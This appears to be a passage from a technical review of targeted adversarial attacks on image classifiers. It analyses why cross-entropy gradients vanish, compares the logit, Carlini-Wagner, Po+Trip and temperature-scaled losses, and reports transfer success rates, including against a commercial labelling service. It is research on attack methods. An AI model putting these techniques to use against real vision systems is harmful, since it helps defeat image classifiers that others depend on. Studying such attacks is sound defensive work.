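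Research on training suggests that losing this one entry can stop a network from improving. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) called this problem "Softmax Collapse" in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*. They trained small networks on tasks such as modular addition, where a network may memorise its training examples long before it can solve new ones. In some runs, performance on new examples improved only until the collapse began. This happened earlier with less precise arithmetic. When they deliberately set the correct class's gradient to zero, the improvement stopped in much the same way. Training changes a network's weights instead of an image's pixels, so this is only indirect evidence about attacks.

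Barron and colleagues easily avoid the error by computing the target's entry as minus the sum of the rivals' entries, which keeps it accurate until the rivals' entries vanish. Computing the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic instead would raise the first threshold to 36.7.

Past the second threshold, the whole gradient is zero, so plain I-FGSM leaves every pixel unchanged. With normalised momentum, the attack divides zero by a norm of zero, which gives NaN ("not a number"). Adding NaN to the running sum makes the sum NaN for the rest of the run. Adding a tiny constant to the norm prevents this, but a zero gradient then contributes nothing and the attack continues in its old direction.

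In half precision, individual pixel derivatives can round to zero much sooner. With a single rival and a margin of 10, the factor $1-p_t$ is about 0.000045. A pixel derivative that would otherwise be 0.0005 becomes about 0.00000002, which rounds to zero, so that pixel stops changing while others continue.

Some nominally 32-bit runs also use less precise arithmetic in places. Mahmood and colleagues point out that the software library PyTorch by default lets Nvidia chips compute convolutions in a format that stores only 10 binary digits after the leading one. This makes the logits less accurate but does not lower the thresholds if the softmax runs in full 32-bit arithmetic.

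### Rounding errors at ordinary margins

Yu and Xu argue that rounding also weakens attacks well below these thresholds. They studied untargeted attacks with full access to networks trained to resist them, mostly on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In one network, the gap between the top two logits ran into the thousands, so the gradient was zero from the start. In two others, the gap never exceeded 10, yet the cross-entropy attack still failed on many images that stronger attacks succeeded on.

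To explain this, Yu and Xu multiplied the logits by a constant before the softmax and estimated the error in the gradient relative to its true size. This relative error was smallest, and attacks were strongest, when the rescaled gap was about 1. They therefore proposed rescaling the logits at every iteration to keep the gap near 1, which improved on ordinary cross-entropy for every network they tested.

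The improvement is real, but Yu and Xu's own results are evidence against rounding as the explanation. On one of the networks with gaps up to 10, they repeated the ordinary attack in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. Going from 16 to 64 bits makes rounding errors trillions of times smaller, yet the attack's success hardly changed. They conclude that higher precision is not a practical remedy. A simpler explanation is that rounding was not the main obstacle for that network.

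Rescaling the logits also changes the gradient's direction, because it changes how much weight each competing class gets. This may be the better explanation. In the other network, the gap was always below 1, so rescaling it to 1 made the logits larger and the softmax more confident. Escaping saturation therefore cannot explain why the attack still became much stronger, reducing the network's accuracy to 53.9% instead of 61.4%.

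Yu and Xu's account of rounding also concerns a different stage of an attack. They suggest that rounding does the most harm near the boundary between two classes, where the gap is close to zero. By the time a targeted attack stalls, it has usually moved far past the surrogate's boundary.

Yu and colleagues later extended the analysis to targeted attacks that have already fooled the network. Their upper bound on the relative error is inversely proportional to $1-p_t$, so it grows as the attack succeeds. With one rival, a margin of 10 and a margin gradient of size 1, the bound is about 0.3% in 32-bit arithmetic. An error that small can reverse a pixel's direction only where the pull and the push almost cancel. In half precision the bound exceeds 2,000%, so the computed gradient could be meaningless. But they tested their theory only on untargeted attacks, and they measured success on the attacked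 network itself, not transfer to a victim.

### What could stall an attack at a margin of 10

Weng and colleagues' cross-entropy attack levelled off at a margin of about 10, but that margin is an average over 20 rivals, so it is not directly comparable with the thresholds for $m$. If the logits of 20 rivals average 10 below the target's, $m$ is at most $10 - \log 20$, or about 7. This is far below 16.6, the value at which 32-bit arithmetic removes the pull towards the target.

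Finite precision therefore cannot explain the plateau in an ordinary 32-bit run, but it could in a 16-bit run, because $m = 7$ is past the threshold for bfloat16 and close to the threshold for half precision.

Momentum can explain the plateau if the attack adds up raw gradients. When $m$ is 7, the factor $1-p_t$ is about 0.0009. If it stayed there for the last 290 of 300 iterations, the gradients from those iterations would together have about a quarter of the weight of one gradient from the start. The signs of the running sum would hardly change, so the image would hardly change either.

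If the attack divides each gradient by its norm, only the gradient's direction is left as an explanation. Zhao and colleagues found that the Carlini-Wagner loss transferred much worse than the logit loss, which gives this explanation some support. The Carlini-Wagner gradient does not shrink gradually as the surrogate grows confident, but it pushes down the logit of the highest-scoring rival class.

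The plateau is harder to explain this way. For a very small $\alpha$, a cross-entropy sign step raises $m$ fastest, yet the margin grew much further under the logit loss, which does not depend on the rivals. Perhaps steps of a practical size overshoot, or the rivals' ranking changes so constantly that much of the progress cancels.

Running the same attack twice, once lowering the cross-entropy and once raising $m$ directly, could separate the two explanations. With normalised momentum, the two runs should produce the same pictures apart from rounding, and if both stall, the cause is the gradient's direction. With raw momentum, the gradients in the two runs would still point the same way for any given picture, so any difference in transfer would come from their size.

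## Which loss functions keep pulling after the surrogate is fooled?

The main alternatives to cross-entropy leave out the softmax, so their gradients have no shrinking factor of $1-p_t$. They also change the direction of each step, which makes it hard to tell whether removing the factor or changing the direction helps.

In the earlier example, an attack targeting cat had brought the logits to 8 for cat, 5 for dog and 4 for wolf. The table gives the derivatives of each loss with respect to the cat, dog and wolf logits, in that order, first at these values and then after cat's logit has risen to 15. A negative derivative means the attack raises that logit.

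| Loss | Cat at 8 | Cat at 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.064, 0.047, 0.017 | −0.00006, 0.00005, 0.00002 |
| Poincaré distance | −0.098, 0.099, 0.072 | −0.058, 0.107, 0.084 |
| Logit loss | −1, 0, 0 | −1, 0, 0 |
| Carlini-Wagner loss | −1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 |
| Logit loss with a source term | −1, 0.2, 0 | −1, 0.2, 0 |

### A gradient meant to grow: Po+Trip

The replacement loss of Li and colleagues has two parts, a Poincaré distance and a triplet term, and later papers call it Po+Trip. The Poincaré ball is a model of curved space in which every point lies inside a ball of radius 1 and distances grow without limit towards the edge. To place an image in the ball, the attack divides the logits by the sum of their absolute values, which gives $u = z/\lVert z \rVert_1$. The destination $v$ is the target's one-hot vector with its 1 reduced by $\xi = 0.0001$, because a point exactly on the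 edge would be infinitely far away. The loss is the distance between the two points:

$$L_{\text{Po}} = \operatorname{arccosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\lVert u-v\rVert_2^2}{(1-\lVert u\rVert_2^2)(1-\lVert v\rVert_2^2)}\right)$$

Because $\xi$ is so small, this is almost exactly a constant plus $\log \lVert u-v\rVert_2^2 - \log(1-\lVert u\rVert_2^2)$. Its gradient with respect to the logits is then

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{Po}}}{\partial z_i} \approx \frac{g_i - \mathrm{sign}(z_i)\,(u \cdot g)}{\lVert z \rVert_1}, \qquad g = \frac{2(u-v)}{\lVert u-v\rVert_2^2} + \frac{2u}{1-\lVert u\rVert_2^2}$$

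The first term of $g$ has length $2/\lVert u-v\rVert_2$, so it grows as the image approaches the target. In Li and colleagues' measurements, the gradient with respect to the pixels also grew, but only mildly.

The division by $\lVert z \rVert_1$ limits this growth. When cat's logit rises from 8 to 15 in the example, $g$ becomes about 18% longer, but $\lVert z \rVert_1$ rises from 17 to 24, which more than cancels the gain. The growth is also limited because an image cannot get near the edge of the ball. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz et al., 2022) found that the logits of trained networks nearly always sum to about zero. The positive logits then make up only half of $\lVert z \rVert_1$, so the target's entry in $u$ cannot exceed 0.5, while its entry in $v$ is 0.9999.

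The triplet term is meant to move the image away from its source class $o$, the class it originally belonged to. With Li and colleagues' definition of distance as an angle, it simplifies to

$$L_{\text{Trip}} = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{|z_o| - |z_t|}{\lVert z \rVert_2} + \gamma\right\}$$

They set $\gamma$ to 0.007 and gave the triplet term a weight of 0.01. The term's gradient becomes zero as soon as the target's logit leads the source's by 0.7% of the length of the logit vector. In a network with 1,000 logits of typical size 2, that lead is about 0.44. The triplet term therefore helps early in the attack and contributes nothing once the target's logit is clearly higher than the source's.

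Li and colleagues built adversarial images on five networks at a time and tested them on a sixth. With random resizing and 20 iterations, the average transfer success rate was 29.1% for cross-entropy, 35.9% for the Poincaré distance alone and 38.0% for the Poincaré distance with a triplet term (Po+Trip). They added the triplet term because the victim also still classified more images correctly when the Poincaré distance was used alone. But on the five surrogates themselves, cross-entropy had succeeded on only 81.2% of the images by the end of the runs, compared with 88.2% for Po+Trip. Part of the improvement may therefore come from fooling the surrogates sooner, which is little evidence of what happens in a stall.

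### A constant gradient: the logit and Carlini-Wagner losses

The logit loss of Zhao and colleagues is simply

$$L_{\text{logit}} = -z_t$$

The logit loss has a derivative of $-1$ with respect to the target logit and 0 with respect to every other logit, whatever the surrogate's confidence. Wang, Wu and Chen (2022) chose it for this constant gradient in *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning*. The gradient with respect to the pixels still varies, because it passes through the rest of the network.

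The Carlini-Wagner loss, from a 2017 paper by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, subtracts the target's logit from the highest rival's:

$$L_{\text{CW}} = \max_{j \neq t} z_j - z_t$$

The derivative of the margin loss is $-1$ for the target class, $+1$ for the highest-scoring rival and 0 for the rest. When another class becomes the highest-scoring rival, the $+1$ moves to it. If the attacker caps the margin, the gradient drops to zero once the margin reaches the cap.

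The Carlini-Wagner loss is close to what cross-entropy becomes late in an attack. If one non-target class has nearly all of the non-target probability, the gradients of the two losses point in the same direction and differ only in size. The gradients of the Carlini-Wagner loss and the logit loss don't shrink, so comparing these two losses is a fairly direct test of whether lowering the logit of the top non-target class helps. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Zhao and colleagues found that the Carlini-Wagner loss did about 20% worse on average than the logit loss.

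Zhang and colleagues came to a similar view of the loss from untargeted attacks. They argued that it moves the logits straight towards the nearest boundary, so it fools the network quickly but does not take the image as far as possible from its correct class. Their alternative, relative cross-entropy, subtracts the average cross-entropy over all $K$ classes from the ordinary one. The logarithms of the softmax denominator cancel, and for a target class this leaves

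$$L_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k z_k - z_t$$

If the logits always add up to about zero, their average contributes almost nothing, and this loss is nearly the logit loss. The two groups arrived at much the same formula, one by removing the softmax and the other by correcting the direction of the step.

### How much the loss changes transfer

The table gives Zhao and colleagues' transfer success rates for cross-entropy, Po+Trip and the logit loss, in percent, after 20, 100 and 300 iterations.

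| Surrogate and victim | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 26.9 / 39.4 / 42.6 | 26.7 / 53.0 / 54.7 | 29.3 / 63.3 / 72.5 |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | 17.3 / 27.3 / 30.4 | 18.8 / 34.2 / 34.4 | 24.0 / 55.7 / 62.7 |
| ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | 2.4 / 3.8 / 4.1 | 2.9 / 6.0 / 5.9 | 3.0 / 7.2 / 9.4 |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 13.1 / 17.3 / 19.4 | 10.1 / 14.7 / 14.7 | 17.2 / 39.7 / 43.7 |
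| VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.6 / 0.6 / 0.7 | 3.6 / 11.7 / 13.2 |
| Inception-v3 to DenseNet-121 | 0.8 / 2.5 / 2.9 | 0.8 / 3.1 / 3.3 | 1.2 / 2.8 / 5.3 |

For attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the success rates of cross-entropy, Po+Trip and the logit loss are within three percentage points of one another after 20 iterations, but the gap widens later. Between iterations 100 and 300, cross-entropy gains 3.2 points, Po+Trip 1.7 and the logit loss 9.2. Weng and colleagues repeated the comparison, averaging five runs, and their final success rates for this pair were all within a point of the originals.

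The loss matters less than the choice of surrogate. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, even the logit loss reached a success rate of only 5.3% on DenseNet-121, and after 100 iterations it was slightly behind Po+Trip. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, cross-entropy never exceeded 1% on any victim, so it had made little progress that could stall. Zhao and colleagues suggest that images transfer better from ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 because those networks have skip connections, which carry signals past some layers.

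They also varied how plausible the target was, using the network's ranking of the classes for the unaltered picture. For the second-ranked class, cross-entropy did best, with 89.9% against 83.8% for the logit loss. For the lowest-ranked class, cross-entropy fell to 25.1%, while the logit loss still reached 52.8%. Weng and colleagues' rerun gave almost the same figures for the logit loss but much lower ones for cross-entropy, 77.4% for the second-ranked class and 7.0% for the lowest. The logit loss therefore seems reliably better for difficult targets, but it is unclear which loss is better for easy ones.

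Every run in the table used random resizing, momentum and smoothing, so the figures show what a new loss adds to those techniques, not what it can do alone, which may be very little. Wang, Wu and Chen used the logit loss throughout, built images on three networks and tested them on a fourth. After 100 iterations, the average transfer success rate was 66.6% when random resizing was the only added technique but 14.1% when a form of momentum was, so a gradient that never shrinks is not enough for good transfer.

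### Is it the size of the gradient or its direction?

Po+Trip is the main evidence that gradient size alone does not explain the stall. Its gradient does not contain $1-p_t$, yet in Weng and colleagues' runs the margin levelled off only slightly later with Po+Trip than with cross-entropy.

The formula suggests a reason. Doubling every logit doubles the margin but does not change $u$, so the Poincaré distance stays the same. The triplet term does not change either, because it depends only on angles. Po+Trip therefore rewards a larger target logit only relative to the other logits, and does not reward a wide margin in itself. For the same reason, the products $z_i \cdot \partial L_{\text{Po}}/\partial z_i$ must add up to zero over all classes. In the example, the gradient stays strong as cat's logit rises, but a growing share of it goes to lowering the rivals' logits. The rivals' derivatives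 add up to 1.7 times the size of cat's when cat's logit is 8, and 3.3 times when it is 15.

Sun and colleagues (2023), in *On Single-Model Transferable Targeted Attacks*, treat both the vanishing gradient in cross-entropy and the "gradient amplification" in Po+Trip as defects to correct. Li and colleagues had introduced this growing gradient as a remedy for noise curing.

One of Zhao and colleagues' side experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of the gradient's direction. They started from random noise, set no limit on how much the pixels could change, and left out momentum, which had harmed performance in this setting. In attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, cross-entropy succeeded on 69.3% of the images after 200 iterations, the logit loss on 84.1% and Po+Trip on 88.1%. With VGG-16 as the victim, the figures were 54.1%, 74.2% and 67.8%. Without momentum, the gradient's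 size can matter only through rounding, so the gap of 15 to 20 points between cross-entropy and the logit loss should come mainly from direction. Rounding may still have played a part, because without a limit on pixel changes, an image may well pass the 32-bit threshold of 16.6.

Runs with momentum are harder to interpret, because the outcome may depend on whether the attack divides each gradient by its norm. Zhao and colleagues' formula includes this division, but *Enhancing Targeted Transferability via Suppressing High-Confidence Labels*, by Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, gives a formula without it. Zeng and colleagues still obtained similar results from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 after 200 iterations, with 44.9% for cross-entropy, 57.5% for Po+Trip and 70.0% for the logit loss. If both formulas match the code, the division makes little difference and gradient size cannot explain most of the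 gap between the losses. This evidence is only suggestive, because published formulas sometimes differ from the code.

Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues offers a clue to what the better direction consists of. They made a single alteration for each target class, starting from a plain grey picture, and added it to all 1,000 test pictures. On ResNet-50, alterations made with the logit loss produced the target label 22.8% of the time, against 9.2% for cross-entropy. On VGG-16, the rates were 65.9% and 20.1%. An alteration that works on many different pictures cannot depend much on the rival classes for any one picture. It probably adds patterns that the network associates with the target, which is what raising $z_t$ alone would encourage.

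### Should the loss hold down other classes?

The logit loss doesn't stop rival logits from rising along with the target's, as they did in Weng and colleagues' runs. If the logits sum to about zero, raising the target's logit must lower the others on average, but a few can still rise, and a victim model may predict one of those classes instead.

Sun and colleagues single out the source class. They point out that its logit may increase under the logit loss, and propose a balanced logit loss that takes account of both the source and the target. Zeng and colleagues use a simple loss of this kind:

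$$L = -(z_t - 0.2\, z_o)$$

Its derivative is $-1$ for the target, $0.2$ for the source and 0 for the rest. Unlike the triplet term, it always pushes against the source class.

Zeng and colleagues single out the source class because the victim model often restores it. They attacked a photograph of a bulbul, a songbird, with "church" as the target. The surrogate, ResNet-50, gave "bulbul" a probability of 0.96 before the attack and 0.0 after it, but the victim, Inception-v3, still gave it 0.87 on the altered picture. This could not be seen in the surrogate's output, so an attack that stops lowering the source class once the surrogate's probability for it nears zero may stop too soon. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) lists this restoring effect alongside the vanishing gradient as a difficulty specific to targeted attacks.

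This is compatible with the poor results of the Carlini-Wagner loss, which also lowers another class's score, if the choice of class matters. Late in an attack, the surrogate's highest-scoring classes other than the target are often similar to the target. Zeng and colleagues give the example of an image with "bulbul" as its target, whose high-scoring classes may include other birds such as the jay. Lowering the "jay" score removes general bird features that the "bulbul" score also depends on. The source class usually has less in common with the target, so lowering its score should reduce the target's score less.

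Zeng and colleagues also pushed down the ten highest-scoring other classes during the last quarter of each run, but they first removed the component of that gradient parallel to the main gradient so that it would not work against the target. Together, the two changes raised transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 from 70.0% to 74.9%, and from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 from 42.6% to 48.1%. From VGG-16 to DenseNet-121, the rate stayed at 13.6%. The gains are small next to the 25 points that separate the logit loss from cross-entropy on the first pair, so rising scores in other classes appear to be a minor flaw of the logit loss.

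### Losses on several surrogates at once

An attacker can also build the image on an ensemble, a group of surrogates whose outputs the attack combines. Li and colleagues had tested Po+Trip only on ensembles, and their victims closely resembled some of the surrogates. When Zhao and colleagues used a similar set of networks, Po+Trip succeeded 56.8% of the time after 20 iterations, compared with 51.6% for cross-entropy. After 100 iterations, Po+Trip reached 84.4%, cross-entropy 87.7% and the logit loss 88.1%. With victims this similar to the surrogates, the choice of loss hardly matters once the attack has converged.

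Differences reappear when the victim's design is unlike that of any surrogate. Zeng and colleagues combined three of the four standard networks and attacked the remaining one:

| Victim | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Logit loss | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 24.4 | 22.5 | 30.7 | 34.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 53.5 | 43.7 | 68.8 | 72.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.3 | 71.9 | 79.0 | 81.8 |
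| VGG-16 | 76.8 | 64.3 | 81.6 | 82.7 |
| Average | 58.0 | 50.6 | 65.0 | 67.9 |

Po+Trip was designed to prevent vanishing gradients, but it came last on every victim, behind even cross-entropy, whose gradient vanishes. Weng and colleagues also found it worst in this setting. Zhao and colleagues saw it fall below cross-entropy in some cases and suggest that its settings suited only the easier ensembles.

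The logit loss also beats cross-entropy by much less here, 7 points on average. An image that must fool three different networks can rely less on the peculiarities of any one, so ensembles may already provide some of the logit loss's benefit.

The relative difference was larger on a commercial system. Zhao and colleagues built 100 images on all four networks and submitted them to Google Cloud Vision, an image-labelling service. They counted an attack as successful if the target, or a class similar in meaning, appeared among the first ten labels. The logit loss succeeded on 18 images, Po+Trip on 8 and cross-entropy on 7.

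### Losses since 2025

More recent proposals mostly build on these losses. *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (2025) works with satellite and aerial images. It gives the usual argument about saturation and adopts the logit loss, then penalizes fine-grained noise to make the alteration smoother. The penalty addresses overfitting, since the logit loss alone already avoids saturation.

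*Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025) makes a different criticism of cross-entropy, that in untargeted attacks a higher loss does not guarantee a wrong label. In its example, a network classifies two altered versions of one small picture. In the first, the correct class has a probability of 30.25% and the network still chooses it. In the second, the correct class has a higher probability, 34.74%, and therefore a lower loss, but the network chooses a wrong class whose probability is higher still. Such a mismatch can happen only near a boundary, where no class has most of the probability, so it has little bearing on a targeted attack that has already saturated the surrogate.

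The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues tested several of these losses with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, by default with momentum as the only extension. Across the twelve other networks and defences, the average success rate was about 4.3% for Po+Trip and about 11.2% for the logit loss. The published averages, 11.6% and 14.8%, are closer because they include success on the surrogate itself, which Po+Trip fooled every time.

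The logit loss, by contrast, fooled ResNet-50 on only 57.2% of the images, although Zhao and colleagues had found that it almost always fooled the surrogate. One possible reason is that this surrogate was harder to attack, since Wang and colleagues recommend newer ResNet weights that resist attacks better. The logit loss raises the target class's logit but doesn't require it to become the highest, so on such a network another class's logit could remain higher.

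Clean Feature Mixup did far better than any of these losses, with about 32% on the same twelve victims. As the surrogate processes the image, this method randomly mixes the image's internal features with those of unaltered pictures. Wang and colleagues conclude that working on a network's intermediate features is more effective than working on its logits. Their results only partly support this, because another method that adjusts intermediate features without random mixing averaged about 6%, below the logit loss.

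## How does softening the logits differ from softening the predicted probabilities?

An attacker can also keep the cross-entropy loss and soften its inputs so that the surrogate looks less certain, but the effect on the gradient depends heavily on which input they soften. Dividing the logits before the softmax delays saturation. Mixing the predicted probabilities with a uniform distribution can make the prediction look just as soft, but the gradient stays as small as before. Smoothing the target label reverses the attack's direction once the margin passes a certain width.

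### Dividing the logits

A temperature $T$ divides every logit before the softmax:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Weng and colleagues borrowed the idea from knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to copy the softened outputs of another. The attack uses $T$ only to compute its loss, so the surrogate's weights and the label it returns stay the same. Training a network at a high temperature is a different technique, related to a defence called defensive distillation. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) reports that high-temperature training makes networks much more resistant to untargeted gradient attacks.

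The derivative of the softened loss with respect to each original logit is

$$\frac{\partial J_T}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{T}\left(p_i^{(T)} - y_i\right)$$

The factor that makes the gradient vanish is now $1 - p_t^{(T)}$, which depends on the margin divided by $T$. Weng and colleagues reason that the softened loss will therefore saturate at a margin of $vT$, where $v$ is the margin at which ordinary cross-entropy saturates. This is exact if the gaps between all the logits grow in proportion. On ResNet-50, ordinary cross-entropy levelled off at a margin of about 10, so a temperature of 5 should allow a margin of about 50. In Weng and colleagues' experiments with $T = 5$ and $T = 20$, the target's logit and its margin kept growing during the run. The highest logit reached roughly 120 and 160 respectively, compared with about 30 for ordinary cross-entropy.

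Temperature scales the rounding thresholds in the same way. In 32-bit arithmetic with one rival class, the target's entry in the gradient rounds to zero at a logit margin of 16.6, and a temperature of 5 raises this margin to about 83.

The extra factor of $1/T$ makes the gradient smaller, but this is harmless because every gradient in the run has the same factor. The sign function removes it, even if the attack adds up raw gradients before taking the sign.

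There is one way to soften the finished probabilities that does work. Raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and dividing by the new total gives

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}} = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

because the original softmax denominator cancels. This is the same operation as dividing the logits, and it has the same gradient. Dividing the logits is safer on a computer, since a probability that has already rounded to zero stays zero whatever its exponent.

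### Blending the probabilities

A blend takes most of its value from the surrogate's probability and the rest from an even distribution over all $N$ classes:

$$\tilde p_i = (1-\lambda)\,p_i + \frac{\lambda}{N}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the target's blended probability can never exceed about 90%. This looks like a cure for overconfidence, but the logits can affect the blend only through $p_i$, which has already saturated. Differentiating $-\log \tilde p_t$ gives

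$$\frac{\partial \tilde J}{\partial z_i} = \frac{(1-\lambda)\,p_t}{(1-\lambda)\,p_t + \lambda/N}\;(p_i - y_i)$$

The bracket on the right is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient. The fraction in front is the same for every class and always less than 1, so blending shrinks the gradient without changing its direction. In exact arithmetic, plain I-FGSM would produce the same image with or without blending.

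Blending can add a second vanishing gradient at the start of the attack. Suppose a target among 1,000 classes has an initial probability of one in a million, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The fraction is then about 0.009, because the even distribution accounts for nearly all of the target's blended probability. Ordinary cross-entropy would have a strong gradient at this point.

### Smoothing the target label

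Label smoothing changes the answer that the loss asks for. Engineers use it in training to discourage overconfidence. It replaces the one-hot label with

$$y'_i = (1-s)\,y_i + \frac{s}{N}$$

and the derivative for each logit becomes $p_i - y'_i$. For 1,000 classes and $s = 0.1$, the new label gives the target 90.01% and each rival 0.01%. The gradient is zero when the surrogate's probabilities match these values, which happens when the target leads every rival by

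$$\log\left(1 + \frac{N(1-s)}{s}\right) = \log 9001 \approx 9.1$$

If the target's probability rises above 90.01%, its derivative becomes positive, and the attack starts lowering the target's logit. A sign-based attack does so in full-sized steps, even if the probability is only slightly above the limit. Label smoothing therefore gives the attack a definite stopping point. The attack reaches it early, when the target's lead over all its rivals combined, the quantity $m$ of Barron and colleagues, is only 2.2.

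### One case through all three

Suppose there are only two classes and the target's logit is 20 higher than the other's. A temperature of 5 reduces this gap to 4 before the softmax, which gives the target a probability of 98.2%. To make the other two methods comparable, let $\lambda$ and $s$ both be 0.036. The blended probability and the smoothed label for the target are then also 98.2%.

| Method | Target's probability in the loss | Probability the label asks for | Derivative for the target's logit |
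|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.999999998 | 1 | −0.000000002 |
| Temperature of 5 | 0.982 | 1 | −0.0036 |
| Blending | 0.982 | 1 | −0.000000002 |
| Label smoothing | 0.999999998 | 0.982 | +0.018 |

The temperature makes the derivative about 1.7 million times larger than in ordinary cross-entropy. Blending makes it 2% smaller, although the target's softened probability is the same in both cases. Label smoothing produces the largest derivative, but with the wrong sign, so it would lower the target's logit until the margin had shrunk from 20 to 4.

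### What a temperature does to the direction

With two classes, the temperature changes only the gradient's size. There is a single rival to push against, so plain I-FGSM would take the same steps at $T = 1$ and $T = 5$, apart from rounding. With more classes, the temperature also decides how the attack divides its downward push among the rivals. Rival $i$'s share is

$$q_i^{(T)} = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_{j\neq t}\exp(z_j/T)}$$

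In the earlier example, with logits of 8 for cat, 5 for dog and 4 for wolf, dog's share was 73%. Ordinary cross-entropy lowered the value of a pixel that raised cat's logit at a rate of 2 and dog's at a rate of 3. With $T = 5$, dog's share falls to 55% and the sum for that pixel becomes $-2 + 0.55 \times 3 = -0.35$, so the attack raises the pixel value instead. Because the sum has changed sign, the difference remains after the attack applies the sign function.

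As $T$ grows, the shares become equal. Every class ends up with a softened probability of about $1/N$, and the gradient with respect to the features $\phi$ approaches

$$\frac{\partial J_T}{\partial \phi} \approx -\frac{1}{T}\left(w_t - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i\right)$$

Weng and colleagues assume that the classifier's weights add up to nearly zero over all classes. The sum then drops out of the gradient and leaves $-w_t/T$, the gradient of the logit loss divided by $T$. Dividing by $T$ doesn't change the gradient's sign, so in a sign-based attack, cross-entropy with a very high temperature moves the picture in almost the same direction as the logit loss. Without their assumption, the gradient's direction in the high-temperature limit is exactly that of Zhang and colleagues' relative cross-entropy, which subtracts the target's logit from the average logit.

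The further apart the logits are, the higher $T$ must be. If the target logit leads by 100, a temperature of 100 reduces the gap to 1, and the probabilities stay close to even. A temperature of 5 leaves a gap of 20, which saturates the softmax unless there are very many competing classes. An attack with a fixed, moderate temperature therefore starts out much like one that uses the logit loss and becomes more like one that uses ordinary cross-entropy as the target's lead grows.

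### Which temperature transfers best

Weng and colleagues ran the standard test at eight temperatures, again with all three extensions. The table gives transfer success rates in percent after 300 iterations.

| Loss | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T = 0.5$ | 19.5 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| $T = 1$ (ordinary cross-entropy) | 42.7 | 18.4 | 0.3 |
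| $T = 2$ | 67.7 | 36.1 | 1.6 |
| $T = 5$ | 77.8 | 47.5 | 7.8 |
| $T = 10$ | 77.0 | 49.3 | 11.7 |
| $T = 20$ | 74.3 | 46.2 | 13.8 |
| $T = 50$ | 72.7 | 44.8 | 14.5 |
| $T = 100$ | 72.3 | 44.7 | 13.9 |
| Logit loss | 71.8 | 43.5 | 13.9 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the success rate by more than half in all three columns. Raising it from 1 to 2 closes most of the gap to the logit loss's success rate for the first two pairs. At $T = 100$, the success rates are within about one percentage point of those for the logit loss, as the formula predicts.

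VGG-16 needs a much higher temperature. With $T = 5$, its transfer to DenseNet-121 reached 7.6% after 100 iterations but gained only 0.2 points in the next 200, so it stalled again. With $T = 50$, it rose from 12.0% to 14.5% over the same 200 iterations. Weng and colleagues found that the best overall temperature was 10 for ResNet-18 and 20 for VGG-19. They conclude that, within a family of networks, those with fewer layers need a higher temperature.

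This pattern comes from two pairs of networks, and depth may not be the cause. Differences in the scale of the logits could produce the same ranking, because a network whose logits grow twice as far apart during the attack needs twice the temperature to get the same softened probabilities.

The best temperature also depends on the victim model. Images built on VGG-19 transferred best to DenseNet-121 at $T = 20$, with a transfer rate of 17.1%. Against VGG-16, which is similar to the surrogate, $T = 10$ did best at 93.1%, compared with 85.3% for $T = 50$ and 43.1% for ordinary cross-entropy.

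### Why a middle temperature can beat both extremes

The advantage of $T = 5$ over $T = 1$ could come from a larger gradient, a better direction or both. Its advantage over $T = 100$ on ResNet-50 is more informative, because the gradient at $T = 100$ hardly shrinks relative to its starting size, so vanishing cannot explain the weaker performance there. A larger logit doesn't explain the difference either, because the highest logit rose further at $T = 100$ than at $T = 5$. The most likely explanation is how each temperature distributes the gradient among the competing classes.

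Suppose a target class has 999 rivals. One rival has the highest logit among them, 20 similar classes have logits 5 lower than that, and the other 978 have logits 20 lower. At $T = 1$, the top rival alone receives 88% of the downward push and the 20 similar classes receive the rest. At $T = 5$, those 21 classes together receive 32%. At $T = 100$, they receive 2.4%, close to the 2.1% they would get if the push were spread evenly over all the rivals.

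Pushing down a single rival class makes the attack depend heavily on how the surrogate ranks the classes. If the push is spread evenly over all 999, most of it goes to classes that neither network would predict, and little goes to the few serious competitors. A middle temperature pushes down a broad group of plausible competitors, which are more likely to be competitors in the victim as well.

Several of Weng and colleagues' other results fit this account. In one experiment, they targeted the class that the surrogate ranked second on the original picture, so the original class was a single strong competitor. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, $T = 5$ reached 92.0%, while $T = 20$ reached 83.0%, barely above ordinary cross-entropy at 81.2%. The result held when they increased the number of pictures from 1,000 to 10,000. Pushing down particular rivals evidently helped here. The best temperature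 was also lower when VGG-19 was the surrogate and VGG-16 the victim, which fits because two similar networks should agree more about which classes compete with the target.

The better temperature also depends on the number of iterations. In transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, $T = 2$ was slightly ahead of $T = 5$ after 20 iterations (34.2% against 33.3%) but 10 points behind after 300. A lower temperature may give a good direction early on but saturate sooner, as the rule of $vT$ would predict.

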